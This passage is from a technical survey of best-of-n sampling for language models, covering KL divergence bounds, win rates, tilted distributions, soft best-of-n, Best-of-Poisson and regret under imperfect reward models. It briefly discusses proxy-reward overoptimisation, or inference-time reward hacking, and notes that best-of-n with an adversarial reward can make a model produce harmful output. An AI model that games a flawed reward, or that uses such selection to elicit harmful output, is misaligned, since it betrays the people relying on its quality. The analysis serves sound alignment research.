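For several years, researchers treated this formula as exact for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to calculate divergences of 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.2 for best-of-512. The samples came from the baseline model at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens. The formula measures divergence from the distribution being sampled, so these figures leave out the divergence caused by lowering the temperature. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) also used the formula, listing 3.17 nats for best-of-64 alongside sampling-based estimates for fine-tuned models.

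In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* called the formula exact, provided that the distribution has no point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). Language models don't meet this condition, since every response they can produce has positive probability.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in fact an upper bound. In their proof, a response y takes up a whole interval of percentiles, from a to b, whose width b − a is π_ref(y). Best-of-n returns y when the highest of n uniform random numbers falls in this interval, so y has probability b^n − a^n. Its likelihood ratio is

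w(y) = (b^n − a^n)/(b − a),

which is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the interval. The KL divergence is the average of w·log w under the base model. Since x·log x is a convex function, replacing the varying ratio within an interval by its average can only lower the result. Adding up the intervals gives

KL(best-of-n‖π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has only two responses, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). The KL divergence is therefore

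log 2 − h(2^(−n)),

where h(x) = −x·log x − (1 − x)·log(1 − x) is the entropy of a two-way choice. It can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because always returning the better response only doubles that response's probability. The formula, by contrast, grows without limit.

The table compares the formula with the exact divergence for this model, for the earlier example with curt, full and checked answers, and for a test that the base model passes once in a thousand attempts. All values are in nats.

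| n | log n − (n − 1)/n | Two equally likely responses | Curt, full and checked answers | Test passed once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.69 | 3.41 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 3.71 |
| 10^6 | 12.8 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

Each exact KL divergence levels off at −log p as n grows, where p is the probability that a response from the base model earns the top reward. Once best-of-n almost always returns a top-scoring response, more draws barely increase the divergence.

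### When the formula is accurate

The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two responses have the same reward, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

2n(n − 1)·Σ_y π_ref(y)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws produce the same response. A batch contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no response has a probability above δ, the sum is at most δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. With n = 64 and δ = 10^(−6), the error is at most 0.008 nats.

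This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, the bound allows an error of 200 nats, but the actual error is about 0.0004. The error depends on how much the ratio n·u^(n−1) varies within the intervals of the responses that best-of-n is likely to return. The ratio varies little within them when each of these responses has a probability well below 1/n. In numerical tests with 10 to 10,000 equally likely responses, Beirami and colleagues found that the true divergence levels off when n is about equal to the number of responses.

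At the other extreme, if the top response has base probability ε and n is much larger than 1/ε, the true divergence is close to log(1/ε) and the formula is too high by about log(nε) − 1. This can happen with short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on four prompts, using the response's log-probability as the reward. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high once n reached about 20. They saw similar trends when the reward favoured short responses. These results are evidence that large errors occur in a real model, but they don't measure how common such errors are, because Beirami and colleagues chose the prompts by hand.

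Tied rewards can make the formula wrong even when every response is extremely rare. In the last column of the table, the passing responses could be a million different programs that would each never appear twice. Best-of-64 on such a test has a divergence of 0.20 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17, because 94% of batches contain no pass and best-of-n then has no basis for choosing among the tied responses. For unit tests and proof checkers, the relevant probability is therefore that of a given reward rather than a given response.

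### Estimating the actual divergence

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator for cases where the formula is too loose. It needs the base model's probability ε of the response that best-of-n returned:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + q·log(q/ε),

where q = 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The calculation treats the returned response as the best the model can produce. That response then occupies the top ε of the percentiles, and q is the chance that it appears among n draws. The last term is its exact contribution to the divergence. The first term treats all other responses as continuous, as the original formula does.

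With n = 1,000 and a returned response that has probability 0.01, the estimate is 4.60 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. If the response has a probability of one in a billion, the estimate agrees with the formula.

If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. A user doesn't know which response that is, so they have to average this estimate over the responses that best-of-n returns. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average is also an upper bound. They haven't proved it, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate never exceeds the value from the original formula, so it is never looser.

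Estimates from single batches can vary widely. One of their test cases has five responses, of which the best has probability 0.0001 and the others are equally likely. At n = 100, the true divergence is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. About 99% of batches miss the best response and give an estimate near log 4 ≈ 1.39, and the rest give one near 3.6. The true divergence stays close to log 4 over a wide range of n, then rises towards log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 once n is large enough for the best response to appear regularly.

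### How many draws a given divergence takes

Setting the formula equal to K and solving for n shows that best-of-n needs at least about

e^(K+1) draws

to reach a divergence of K nats. This comes to about 400 draws for 5 nats, 60,000 for 10 nats and 1.3 billion for 20 nats. OpenAI gives the same figure of 60,000 and concludes that best-of-n is suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats. If responses have significant probabilities or rewards tie, the number of draws is larger, and a divergence above −log p is out of reach for any n.

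When rewards are continuous, best-of-n has the largest KL divergence from the base model of any rule that returns one of n draws. Under any such rule, an event with base probability p has an output probability of at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, since the event must occur somewhere in the batch. For every p, best-of-n attains this bound on the top-scoring fraction p of responses. It therefore concentrates its output as much as any rule can, which by convexity maximizes the KL divergence.

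The limit applies to a fixed number of draws. Rejection sampling with a hard constraint, which draws until a response meets a reward threshold, reaches a divergence of K nats with e^K draws on average, a factor of e fewer than a fixed number of draws requires. Beirami and colleagues, who call this procedure rewind-and-repeat, found an unbiased estimator of its divergence that uses only the number of draws. If the sampler succeeds on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1.

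Soft best-of-n, which picks from the batch at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), moves less far. For rewards between 0 and R_max, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds its divergence from the base model by

log[n/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R_max/β))].

This bound approaches R_max/β as n grows, but the divergence itself can have a much lower limit. Phan and colleagues prove that the divergence of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the tilted distribution it approximates. In the example with curt, full and checked answers and β = 0.434, the first bound approaches 4.61 nats, but the tilted distribution is only 1.36 nats from the base model. Ordinary best-of-n approaches 4.61 nats in this example because it almost always returns the checked answer when n is large.

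### Continuous outputs and other divergences

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a proof of the same bound that also covers tied rewards and continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

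Here the two starting distributions are those of an exponentially distributed random number and of the largest of n such numbers. The divergence between them is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. An increasing function turns the first number into the reward of a single draw and the second into the reward of the best of n. A second operation turns each reward into a response, choosing at random in the base model's proportions if several responses share that reward. Neither operation can increase the divergence, so the divergence between the best-of-n responses and the base model's is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The bound is an equality if both operations can be reversed, which happens when each response has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.

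The argument works for any divergence that obeys the data processing inequality, so Mroueh obtains bounds for several divergences. In the table, total variation lies between 0 and 1. The squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, lies between 0 and 2.

| Divergence of best-of-n from the base model | Upper bound | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
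|---|---|---|---|
| KL(best-of-n‖π_ref) | log n − (n − 1)/n | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| KL(π_ref‖best-of-n) | n − 1 − log n | 12.2 | 992 |
| χ² | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 7.26 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Rényi of order α | log[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) | 2.11 for α = 2 | 6.22 for α = 2 |

With continuous rewards and large n, e^KL is about n/e, the average coverage coefficient C is about n/2, and the maximum coverage coefficient C∞ is n. These three measures of distance are within a factor of e of one another, so KL divergence is a reasonable guide to the number of draws for best-of-n, unlike for many other targets.

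The two directions of KL differ far more. At n = 1,000, the divergence from the base model to best-of-n is 992 nats, because best-of-n almost never returns a response from the lower-ranked half of the base model's output. As with hard constraints, this direction is irrelevant to sampling cost.

### Win rate

Developers often report a win rate, the probability that the selected response scores higher than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting as half. For best-of-n it is at most

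n/(n + 1).

To see why, suppose we draw n + 1 responses, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as its opponent. Without ties, each response is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Best-of-n therefore wins at most 80% of the time with four draws, 94% with 16 and 99.9% with 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that repeated responses lower the win rate by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two draws are the same, if different responses always have different rewards. As n grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is the probability of the highest-reward response, because the opponent also produces that response with probability ε and a tie counts as half a win. In the two-outcome example, the limit is 75%.

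The win rate rises quickly while the KL divergence grows slowly, which helps explain why best-of-n does well in comparisons of reward at equal KL divergence. Comparisons that use the formula overstate best-of-n's divergence, so its true trade-off is at least as good as they show.

Rewind-and-repeat has a lower win rate than best-of-n at a given divergence, but a higher one at a given average number of draws. With continuous rewards and a divergence of 5 nats, rewind-and-repeat loses to the base model 0.34% of the time and takes 148 draws on average, while best-of-n loses 0.25% of the time and takes about 400 draws. Raising rewind-and-repeat's threshold until it also takes 400 draws on average lowers its loss rate to 0.12% and increases its divergence to 6 nats.

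### A limit on distance, not a guarantee of quality

The KL bound and the win-rate bound hold for any reward function, including a bad one. If a developer reverses the sign of the reward, best-of-n returns the worst response in each batch. With continuous rewards, its KL divergence and its win rate under the reversed reward are the same as before.

Beirami and colleagues suggest that the KL bound could help risk-management teams ensure that a deployed system does not drift too far from a safe base model. They also note that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to make a model produce harmful output. Both statements are compatible with the bound, because a small divergence allows a large increase in a rare behaviour. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a serious flaw and the reward model always ranks these responses first. Best-of-128 then returns a flawed response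 12% of the time. If selection leaves the relative frequencies of the other responses unchanged, the KL divergence is only 0.46 nats, far below the bound of 3.86.

The bound does limit how much the average reward can rise. Mroueh shows that if rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from best-of-n is at most

σ·√(2·(log n − (n − 1)/n)).

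For σ = 1, this limit allows a gain of up to 1.92 at n = 16 and 3.44 at n = 1,000. If the rewards are exactly normal, the actual gains are 1.77 and 3.24, so the limit is fairly tight. Going from 16 to 1,000 draws takes more than 60 times as many samples but does not quite double the gain.

These gains are in the reward used for selection. If that reward differs from the true reward by at most e₀ on every response, the gain in true reward differs from the measured gain by at most 2·e₀ times the total variation distance, and so by less than 2·e₀. Learned reward models rarely have such a guarantee, and best-of-n favours the responses that they overrate. Optimising a learned proxy too far can lower true performance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and measuring how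 the gold score changes as a policy optimises the proxy.

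## How closely best-of-n matches the exponentially tilted distribution

For a given KL divergence from the base model, no distribution earns a higher mean reward than the exponentially tilted one. Best-of-n usually needs somewhat more divergence to earn the same reward. Comparing the objective for any distribution π with its value at π* gives

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π_ref) + (E_*[r] − E_π[r])/β.

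If we choose β so that both distributions have the same mean reward, the last term vanishes, and π's extra KL divergence from the base model equals its divergence from the tilted distribution. If we instead fix the same KL budget for both, KL(π‖π*) is at most the shortfall in reward divided by β. So any method that nearly matches the best reward within the budget must also nearly match the tilted distribution.

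### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 draws has a mean reward of 2.51 and a KL divergence from the base model of log 100 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats. The exponentially tilted distribution has a mean reward of 1/β, a standard deviation of 1, and a KL divergence of half its squared mean. With β ≈ 0.40, its mean reward is also 2.51, but its KL divergence is only 3.14 nats.

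| n | Mean reward | KL of best-of-n | KL of the tilted distribution with the same mean | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 7.42 | 0.79 |

At 3.62 nats, the tilted distribution would have a mean reward of 2.69, the most that Mroueh's bound allows. Best-of-100 gets 93% of that.

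The excess arises because best-of-n produces a narrower range of rewards than the tilted distribution with the same mean, which increases KL divergence without raising the mean. Best-of-100 scores below 1.5 only 0.1% of the time, compared with 16% for the tilted distribution, and above 4 only 0.3% of the time, compared with 6.8%.

Best-of-100 reaches the same mean reward as this tilted distribution with only 100 draws. By the lower bound for selection rules, any rule needs at least about 670 draws to come within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the distribution itself.

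### Long responses made of independent symbols

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study what happens as responses get longer. In their model, a response consists of m symbols drawn independently from one distribution p over a finite alphabet, and the reward is the sum of a fixed score for each symbol. They set n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per symbol, and compare best-of-n with the tilted distribution whose KL divergence is mδ. They prove that

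KL(best-of-n‖π*)/m → 0 as m grows.

The proof relies on symbol frequencies. The probability that the base model produces a response with symbol frequencies φ is about exp(−m·KL(φ‖p)). A batch of exp(mδ) draws therefore almost certainly includes a response with frequencies close to any given φ within δ nats of p, and none with frequencies much farther away. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward, whose frequencies are close to those of the tilted distribution. The two methods therefore have the same reward per symbol in the limit, and the identity above then gives a limit on the divergence.

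The theorem still allows the total divergence to grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than m. This happens when each token has an independent, normally distributed score. With a budget of 0.05 nats per token, best-of-n is about 0.9 nats from the tilted distribution for 200 tokens, where n is about 22,000, and about 2.0 nats from it for 2,000 tokens. The divergence per token falls from 0.0046 to 0.0010 nats, but n grows to e^100, far more draws than anyone could make.

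The result also gives little information about small n. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with three symbols, m = 10 and δ = 0.11, so n is about 3. They describe the average symbol frequencies under best-of-3 as "remarkably close" to the tilted ones. By a normal approximation, however, best-of-3 achieves only about 55% of the tilted distribution's gain in reward. The KL divergence of best-of-3 is at most 0.43 nats, while that of the tilted distribution is 1.1, the full budget.

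Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M:

KL(best-of-n‖π*) ≤ √(2π)·(M/β)·(e^(2M/β) − 1)/√n,

where β is the value at which the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of log n. A tilted distribution's KL divergence cannot exceed 2M/β, so e^(2M/β) is at least n, and the bound grows with n instead of shrinking. At n = 100 it is at least 57 nats, so it doesn't show that the two distributions are close.

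Even in the limit, low rewards are much rarer under best-of-n than under the tilted distribution. Suppose a base-model response reaches some reward level with probability exp(−ma), where a is less than δ. The chance that all n draws fall short of that level is about exp(−e^(m(δ−a))), which shrinks doubly exponentially in m, while the chance of falling short under the tilted distribution shrinks only exponentially. Yang and colleagues' conjecture that the probability of an unusual reward shrinks at the same exponential rate under both distributions therefore fails for low rewards.

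The assumption of independent symbols is unrealistic for language. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the limit to Markov sources, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, each depending on two successive contexts. They again set n = exp(mδ) and proved that the divergence per symbol goes to zero.

A language model with a limited context window satisfies the Markov assumption if the state is the whole context. The number of possible states is then enormous, and the theorem gives no convergence rate, so real responses may be far too short for the limit to apply. The assumption of a local reward is also restrictive, because a judgment of a finished response, such as whether a proof is valid, is generally not a sum of local scores.

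### When the two are equal

Best-of-n gives a response at percentile u a likelihood ratio of n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u). With continuous rewards, best-of-n is therefore always the tilted distribution for some reward, namely log u with β = 1/(n − 1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for n of at least 2 and rewards that never tie, it matches the tilted distribution for the actual reward if and only if

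r = b + β·(n − 1)·log u,

where b is the highest reward. Each halving of the percentile then lowers the reward by the same amount. Such a reward has a ceiling near which most responses score, and a long tail of poor responses. If a reward has this shape, it matches best-of-n for every n, with β shrinking as n grows.

For d equally likely responses whose rewards follow this formula, best-of-n no longer matches the tilted distribution exactly, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the divergence between the two is about n/(8(n − 2)d²) for large d and n of at least 4. With n = 10 and d = 100, this is about 0.000016 nats.

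This result may also explain an observation by Yang and colleagues. They compared the two methods on single symbols, using randomly generated distributions p and q with log q as the reward. With more than 1,000 symbols, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten symbols, it stayed below 0.5 nats. A common way to generate a random q is to draw uniform numbers and divide them by their sum. The reward is then the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant, which is almost exactly the equality case. If they used this method, their result is weak evidence about other rewards.

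The table shows how the shape of the reward distribution affects best-of-100, which has a KL divergence of 3.615 nats in every row.

| Reward under the base model | Mean reward of best-of-100 | KL of the tilted distribution with the same mean | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the percentile | −0.01 | 3.615 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 3.615 | <0.001 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.51 | 3.144 | 0.47 |
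| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.19 | 2.541 | 1.07 |

The excess is larger when the reward has a longer upper tail. A small share of responses with extremely high rewards can then raise the tilted distribution's mean reward, while best-of-n uses only the ranks of the rewards, not the gaps between them. Any increasing transformation of the reward therefore leaves best-of-n unchanged but can change the tilted distribution.

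The uniform row also applies to win rates, because the win rate against the base model is the mean percentile. For continuous rewards, the excess on this scale is at most only 0.023 nats, at n = 3. This agrees with plots by Beirami and colleagues, in which best-of-n comes close to the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence.

### Few responses and tied rewards

When only a few responses are possible, best-of-n can have twice the KL divergence needed to reach its mean reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.239 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, but the tilted distribution reaches the same mean at 0.21 nats.

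The difference comes mainly from the middle response. Best-of-4 raises its probability from 20% to 50% because that response ranks above the worst one. Its reward is only slightly higher than the worst response's, so the tilted distribution raises its probability only to 21% and gives more probability to the best response. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the optimal trade-off only at around n = 50, when it nearly always returns the best response.

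Ties don't always spoil the match. If the reward is simply pass or fail, best-of-n raises the probability of passing and leaves the odds among passing responses, and among failing ones, unchanged. Tilting does the same, so best-of-n is exactly a tilted distribution for some β. (The condition for equality above does not cover this case because it assumes that rewards never tie.)

The usual way of pairing n with a KL budget, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, fails for the test that the base model passes once in a thousand attempts. The formula gives 3.17 nats for best-of-64. A tilted distribution with that KL divergence would pass the test 56% of the time, whereas best-of-64 passes 6% of the time. With three or more tied reward levels, best-of-n generally differs from every tilted distribution, as in the three-response example.

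### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks a response from the batch with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so it uses the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with β fixed, the distribution of its output approaches the tilted distribution.

The weights in a batch add up to n times their average, so the sampler in effect uses the batch average in place of Z. If a batch contains the response y, the expected average is Z·(1 + (w(y) − 1)/n). By Jensen's inequality, the sampler returns y with probability at least π*(y)/(1 + (w(y) − 1)/n). Taking logarithms and averaging over the target gives

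KL(π*‖soft best-of-n) ≤ E_*[log(1 + (w − 1)/n)] ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/n).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves the outer bound, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* restates it in terms of the coverage coefficient C. For normal rewards with β = 0.40, C is about 540, so about 10,500 draws guarantee a divergence of at most 0.05 nats. With 100 draws, the outer bound is 1.85 nats, but the middle expression is about 0.6 because rare responses with very large ratios affect it less.

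A guarantee that uses only the range of the reward is much weaker. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats this way takes about 55,000 draws. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, C is 5 and about 40 draws are enough.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also presents a proof that the divergence cannot shrink faster than 1/n, but a direct calculation contradicts this. Take two equally likely responses with weights of 1 and 10. The tilted distribution returns the better one 90.9% of the time, and soft best-of-10 returns it 89.2% of the time. The divergence is 0.0016 nats, while the upper bound is 0.065. For large n, expanding the batch average around Z gives

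KL(π*‖soft best-of-n) ≈ Var_*(w)/(2n²),

where Var_*(w) is the variance of w under the target. The error therefore falls with the square of n once n is large enough. Reaching that point can still take many draws, since no selection rule can give a response a likelihood ratio above n.

For a sequence of m independent symbols with additive rewards, C is a product of m equal factors, so the number of draws that the bound requires also grows exponentially with m. Ordinary best-of-n, too, needs exponentially many draws to raise the average score by a fixed amount ε. If each symbol's score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a minimum of about exp(2mε²) draws, or 8.9 million for 200 symbols and ε = 0.2. Selecting each symbol separately avoids the exponential growth, but it requires a reward for every candidate symbol.

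The earlier limits on soft best-of-n's divergence from the base model can differ a lot. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* replaces each reward with its percentile, which the researchers estimate in their experiments from 256 responses per prompt. On this scale, with n = 16 and β = 0.1, the paper's bound is 2.77 nats. The divergence of ordinary best-of-16 gives a limit of 1.84 nats, and the divergence of the tilted distribution gives a limit of 1.30 nats.

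Researchers can also use the weights to calculate averages directly, without randomly choosing a response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this to check whether results from best-of-n depend on the selection method. For each test prompt, it reweights a pool of 8,192 responses by exponential tilting and calculates the mean reward and KL divergence exactly within the pool. The divergence is measured from the pool rather than from the base model, so it cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats.

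### Drawing a random number of responses

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. The sampler draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the best. The added draw ensures that there is always something to return. With continuous rewards, the winning percentile has density

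(1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)).

Averaging u^k over a Poisson-distributed k gives e^(−μ(1−u)), which is exponential in u. If the reward is the percentile, the tilted distribution is also exponential in u, and the Best-of-Poisson density differs only by an extra factor of 1 + μu. Khalaf and colleagues report that, at equal mean reward, Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's. Evaluating their formulas gives a smaller maximum difference of about 0.0007 nats, at μ between 3 and 4.

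This is a small improvement over ordinary best-of-n, whose excess on the same scale is at most 0.023 nats. The main practical advantage is that μ can vary continuously, while n must be a whole number. For example, the KL divergence jumps from 0 at n = 1 to 0.19 nats at n = 2.

A small change removes the remaining gap. Instead of always adding one, the sampler can redraw the Poisson number whenever it is zero. The density then becomes

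μ·e^(−μ(1−u))/(1 − e^(−μ)),

which is exactly the tilted distribution for percentile rewards with β = 1/μ. The average number of responses is μ/(1 − e^(−μ)), which equals C∞ for this target. By Goc and Flamich's lower bound, no exact sampler that examines base-model draws in order can use fewer on average. Rejection sampling has the same average cost but needs to know each response's percentile, while this method only has to compare the responses in the batch.

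These guarantees apply to percentile rewards. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks, so it has the same difficulty when the size of the reward matters. For normal rewards and an average of 100 draws, its KL divergence again exceeds that of the tilted distribution by about 0.47 nats.

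## Coverage and the sample budget when the reward model is imperfect

More draws bring a sampler closer to the responses that its reward model prefers, but these are not always the best responses. With an imperfect reward model, drawing too many responses can be as harmful as drawing too few. Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off in their sample-and-evaluate framework, where an algorithm sees the base-model probabilities and reward-model scores r̂ of n responses, but not their true rewards r*. Both rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the reward model's error is its mean squared error on responses from the base model:

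ε² = E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²].

Here ε is a reward error, not a total variation distance. If ε = 0.1, every score may be off by 0.1, or one score in a hundred may be off by 1 while the rest are correct. Rare, large errors do more damage because selection picks the highest scores.

The measure of performance is regret, the expected true reward of a comparator π* minus that of the algorithm's output. The comparator can be any distribution over responses, such as the base model conditioned on a correct answer. The comparator's average and maximum coverage coefficients are C and C∞.

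### The regret that remains with unlimited draws

Suppose that the base model's responses fall into C equally likely groups and the reward model scores every response 0. One group has a true reward of ε√C, and all the others have 0. The mean squared error is then (1/C)·ε²C = ε², as required. A comparator that draws only from the good group earns ε√C and has coverage coefficient C. The algorithm has no information about which group is good. Whatever it does, some group receives at most 1/C of its output, and if that is the good group, the regret is at least

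ε√C·(1 − 1/C).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.099, and more draws cannot reduce it. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any base model, any algorithm and any coverage level of at least 16 that the base model allows, there are rewards for which the regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²).

The same expression also limits how badly the reward model can misjudge the comparator. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

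E_*[|r̂ − r*|] = E_ref[w·|r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]·ε²) = √(C·ε²).

A comparator farther from the base model therefore requires a more accurate reward model as well as more draws. Since C is at least e^KL, a comparator 10 nats away has a C of at least 22,000. Keeping √(C·ε²) below 0.1 then requires an ε below 0.0007.

Too few draws cause regret even if the reward model is perfect. A simplified version of the construction by Huang and colleagues shows why. Number the responses 1, 2, 3 and so on. The base model returns response i with probability 3/4^i, and the comparator returns it with probability 1/2^i, so the likelihood ratio is 2^i/3. (Capping the ratio at 2^20 from response 21 onwards keeps C finite, at 7.7.) The KL divergence is only 0.29 nats. Suppose that only responses numbered above m earn a reward, which is 1. The comparator earns 2^(−m) on average, but n draws contain such a response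 with probability at most n/4^m. If 2^m = 2n, the regret is at least

1/(2n) − 1/(4n) = 1/(4n).

Huang and colleagues prove that, on some problems where C is small, any algorithm that uses n draws, with n up to about 1/ε, has regret of at least order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing regret to order ε therefore takes at least about 1/ε draws.

### The best n for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

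R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided that n is at least a constant multiple of C·log(R_max/ε). The proof compares best-of-n with an imaginary rejection sampler that knows the comparator and uses the same n draws. This sampler misses some of the comparator's probability, which gives the term that falls like C/n. Best-of-n always returns a response whose score r̂ is at least as high as that of the sampler's choice. Its true reward may be lower, but best-of-n has a likelihood ratio of at most n, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above, its average reward error is then at most √(n·ε²).

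The table shows the two terms for R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, without the constants and the logarithm.

| n | C/n | √(n·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.545 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.271 |
| 159 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.326 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.707 | 0.709 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), or 159. With the logarithm included, the best n is about 440 and the sum is 0.31. The hidden constants could change these figures further, so the formula is more reliable for how the best n scales than for its value. Dividing ε by eight raises the best n fourfold and lowers the regret bound fourfold, while √(C·ε²) falls eightfold.

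This slower improvement is a limitation of best-of-n itself. Huang and colleagues show that, for every n, best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, on some problem with small C. No n chosen in advance therefore avoids this regret on all such problems. The theorem doesn't imply that best-of-n must get worse with n on any particular problem, because the bad problem can differ for each n.

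Best-of-n does better if C∞ is not much larger than C. An average coverage coefficient still allows about C/n of the comparator's probability to lie on responses with ratios above n, which n draws will mostly miss. If no ratio exceeds C∞, the probability of failing to imitate the comparator falls exponentially once n passes C∞, and the regret bound becomes

R_max·exp(−n/C∞) + √(n·ε²).

Choosing n near C∞·log(R_max/ε) gives a regret of order √(C∞·ε²·log(R_max/ε)). If C∞ is close to C, this matches the unavoidable regret except for the logarithmic factor.

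Pass-or-fail tasks meet this condition, because the best comparator is the base model conditioned on passing, for which C = C∞. Suppose that 1% of the base model's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them 1. Another 0.01% are flawed, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them 1.01. The rest have a reward and a score of 0. Then ε is about 0.01 and C∞ is 100. Best-of-n returns a good response if the batch contains at least one good response and no flawed one, which has probability

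0.9999^n − 0.9899^n.

This is 63% at n = 100 and peaks at 95% near n = 460, the value of C∞·log(R_max/ε). It falls to 37% at n = 10,000 and below 0.01% at n = 100,000. A user who sees only r̂ would not notice the decline, because the average r̂ keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues derive conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward must eventually lower the true reward. They also propose HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing parameters such as n to avoid this decline.

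### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n, the single number n determines both how thoroughly the sampler searches and how far its output can move from the base model. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two. Its target maximises

E_π[r̂] − β·½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

which replaces the KL penalty with half the χ² divergence. This penalty suits the problem because the average reward error under π is at most √(C_π·ε²), where C_π is the average coverage coefficient of π. A limit on χ² therefore limits the damage from reward errors. A KL penalty does so less reliably, because rare responses with enormous ratios barely affect it.

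The solution weights responses linearly instead of exponentially:

w(y) = max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β,

where the threshold λ makes the average of w under the base model equal to 1. Responses that score below λ are never returned. The algorithm samples from this target in five steps:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, r̂ − λ)/β averages 1 over the batch. After sorting the scores, this takes a single pass.
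3. Set M = (R_max − λ)/β, the largest weight any response could have.
4. Go through n further draws, accepting each with probability w/M, and return the first accepted response.
5. If no draw is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

The largest ratio determines how many draws this takes. Since max(0, z) is at least z, the condition on λ implies that λ is at least E_ref[r̂] − β, and therefore

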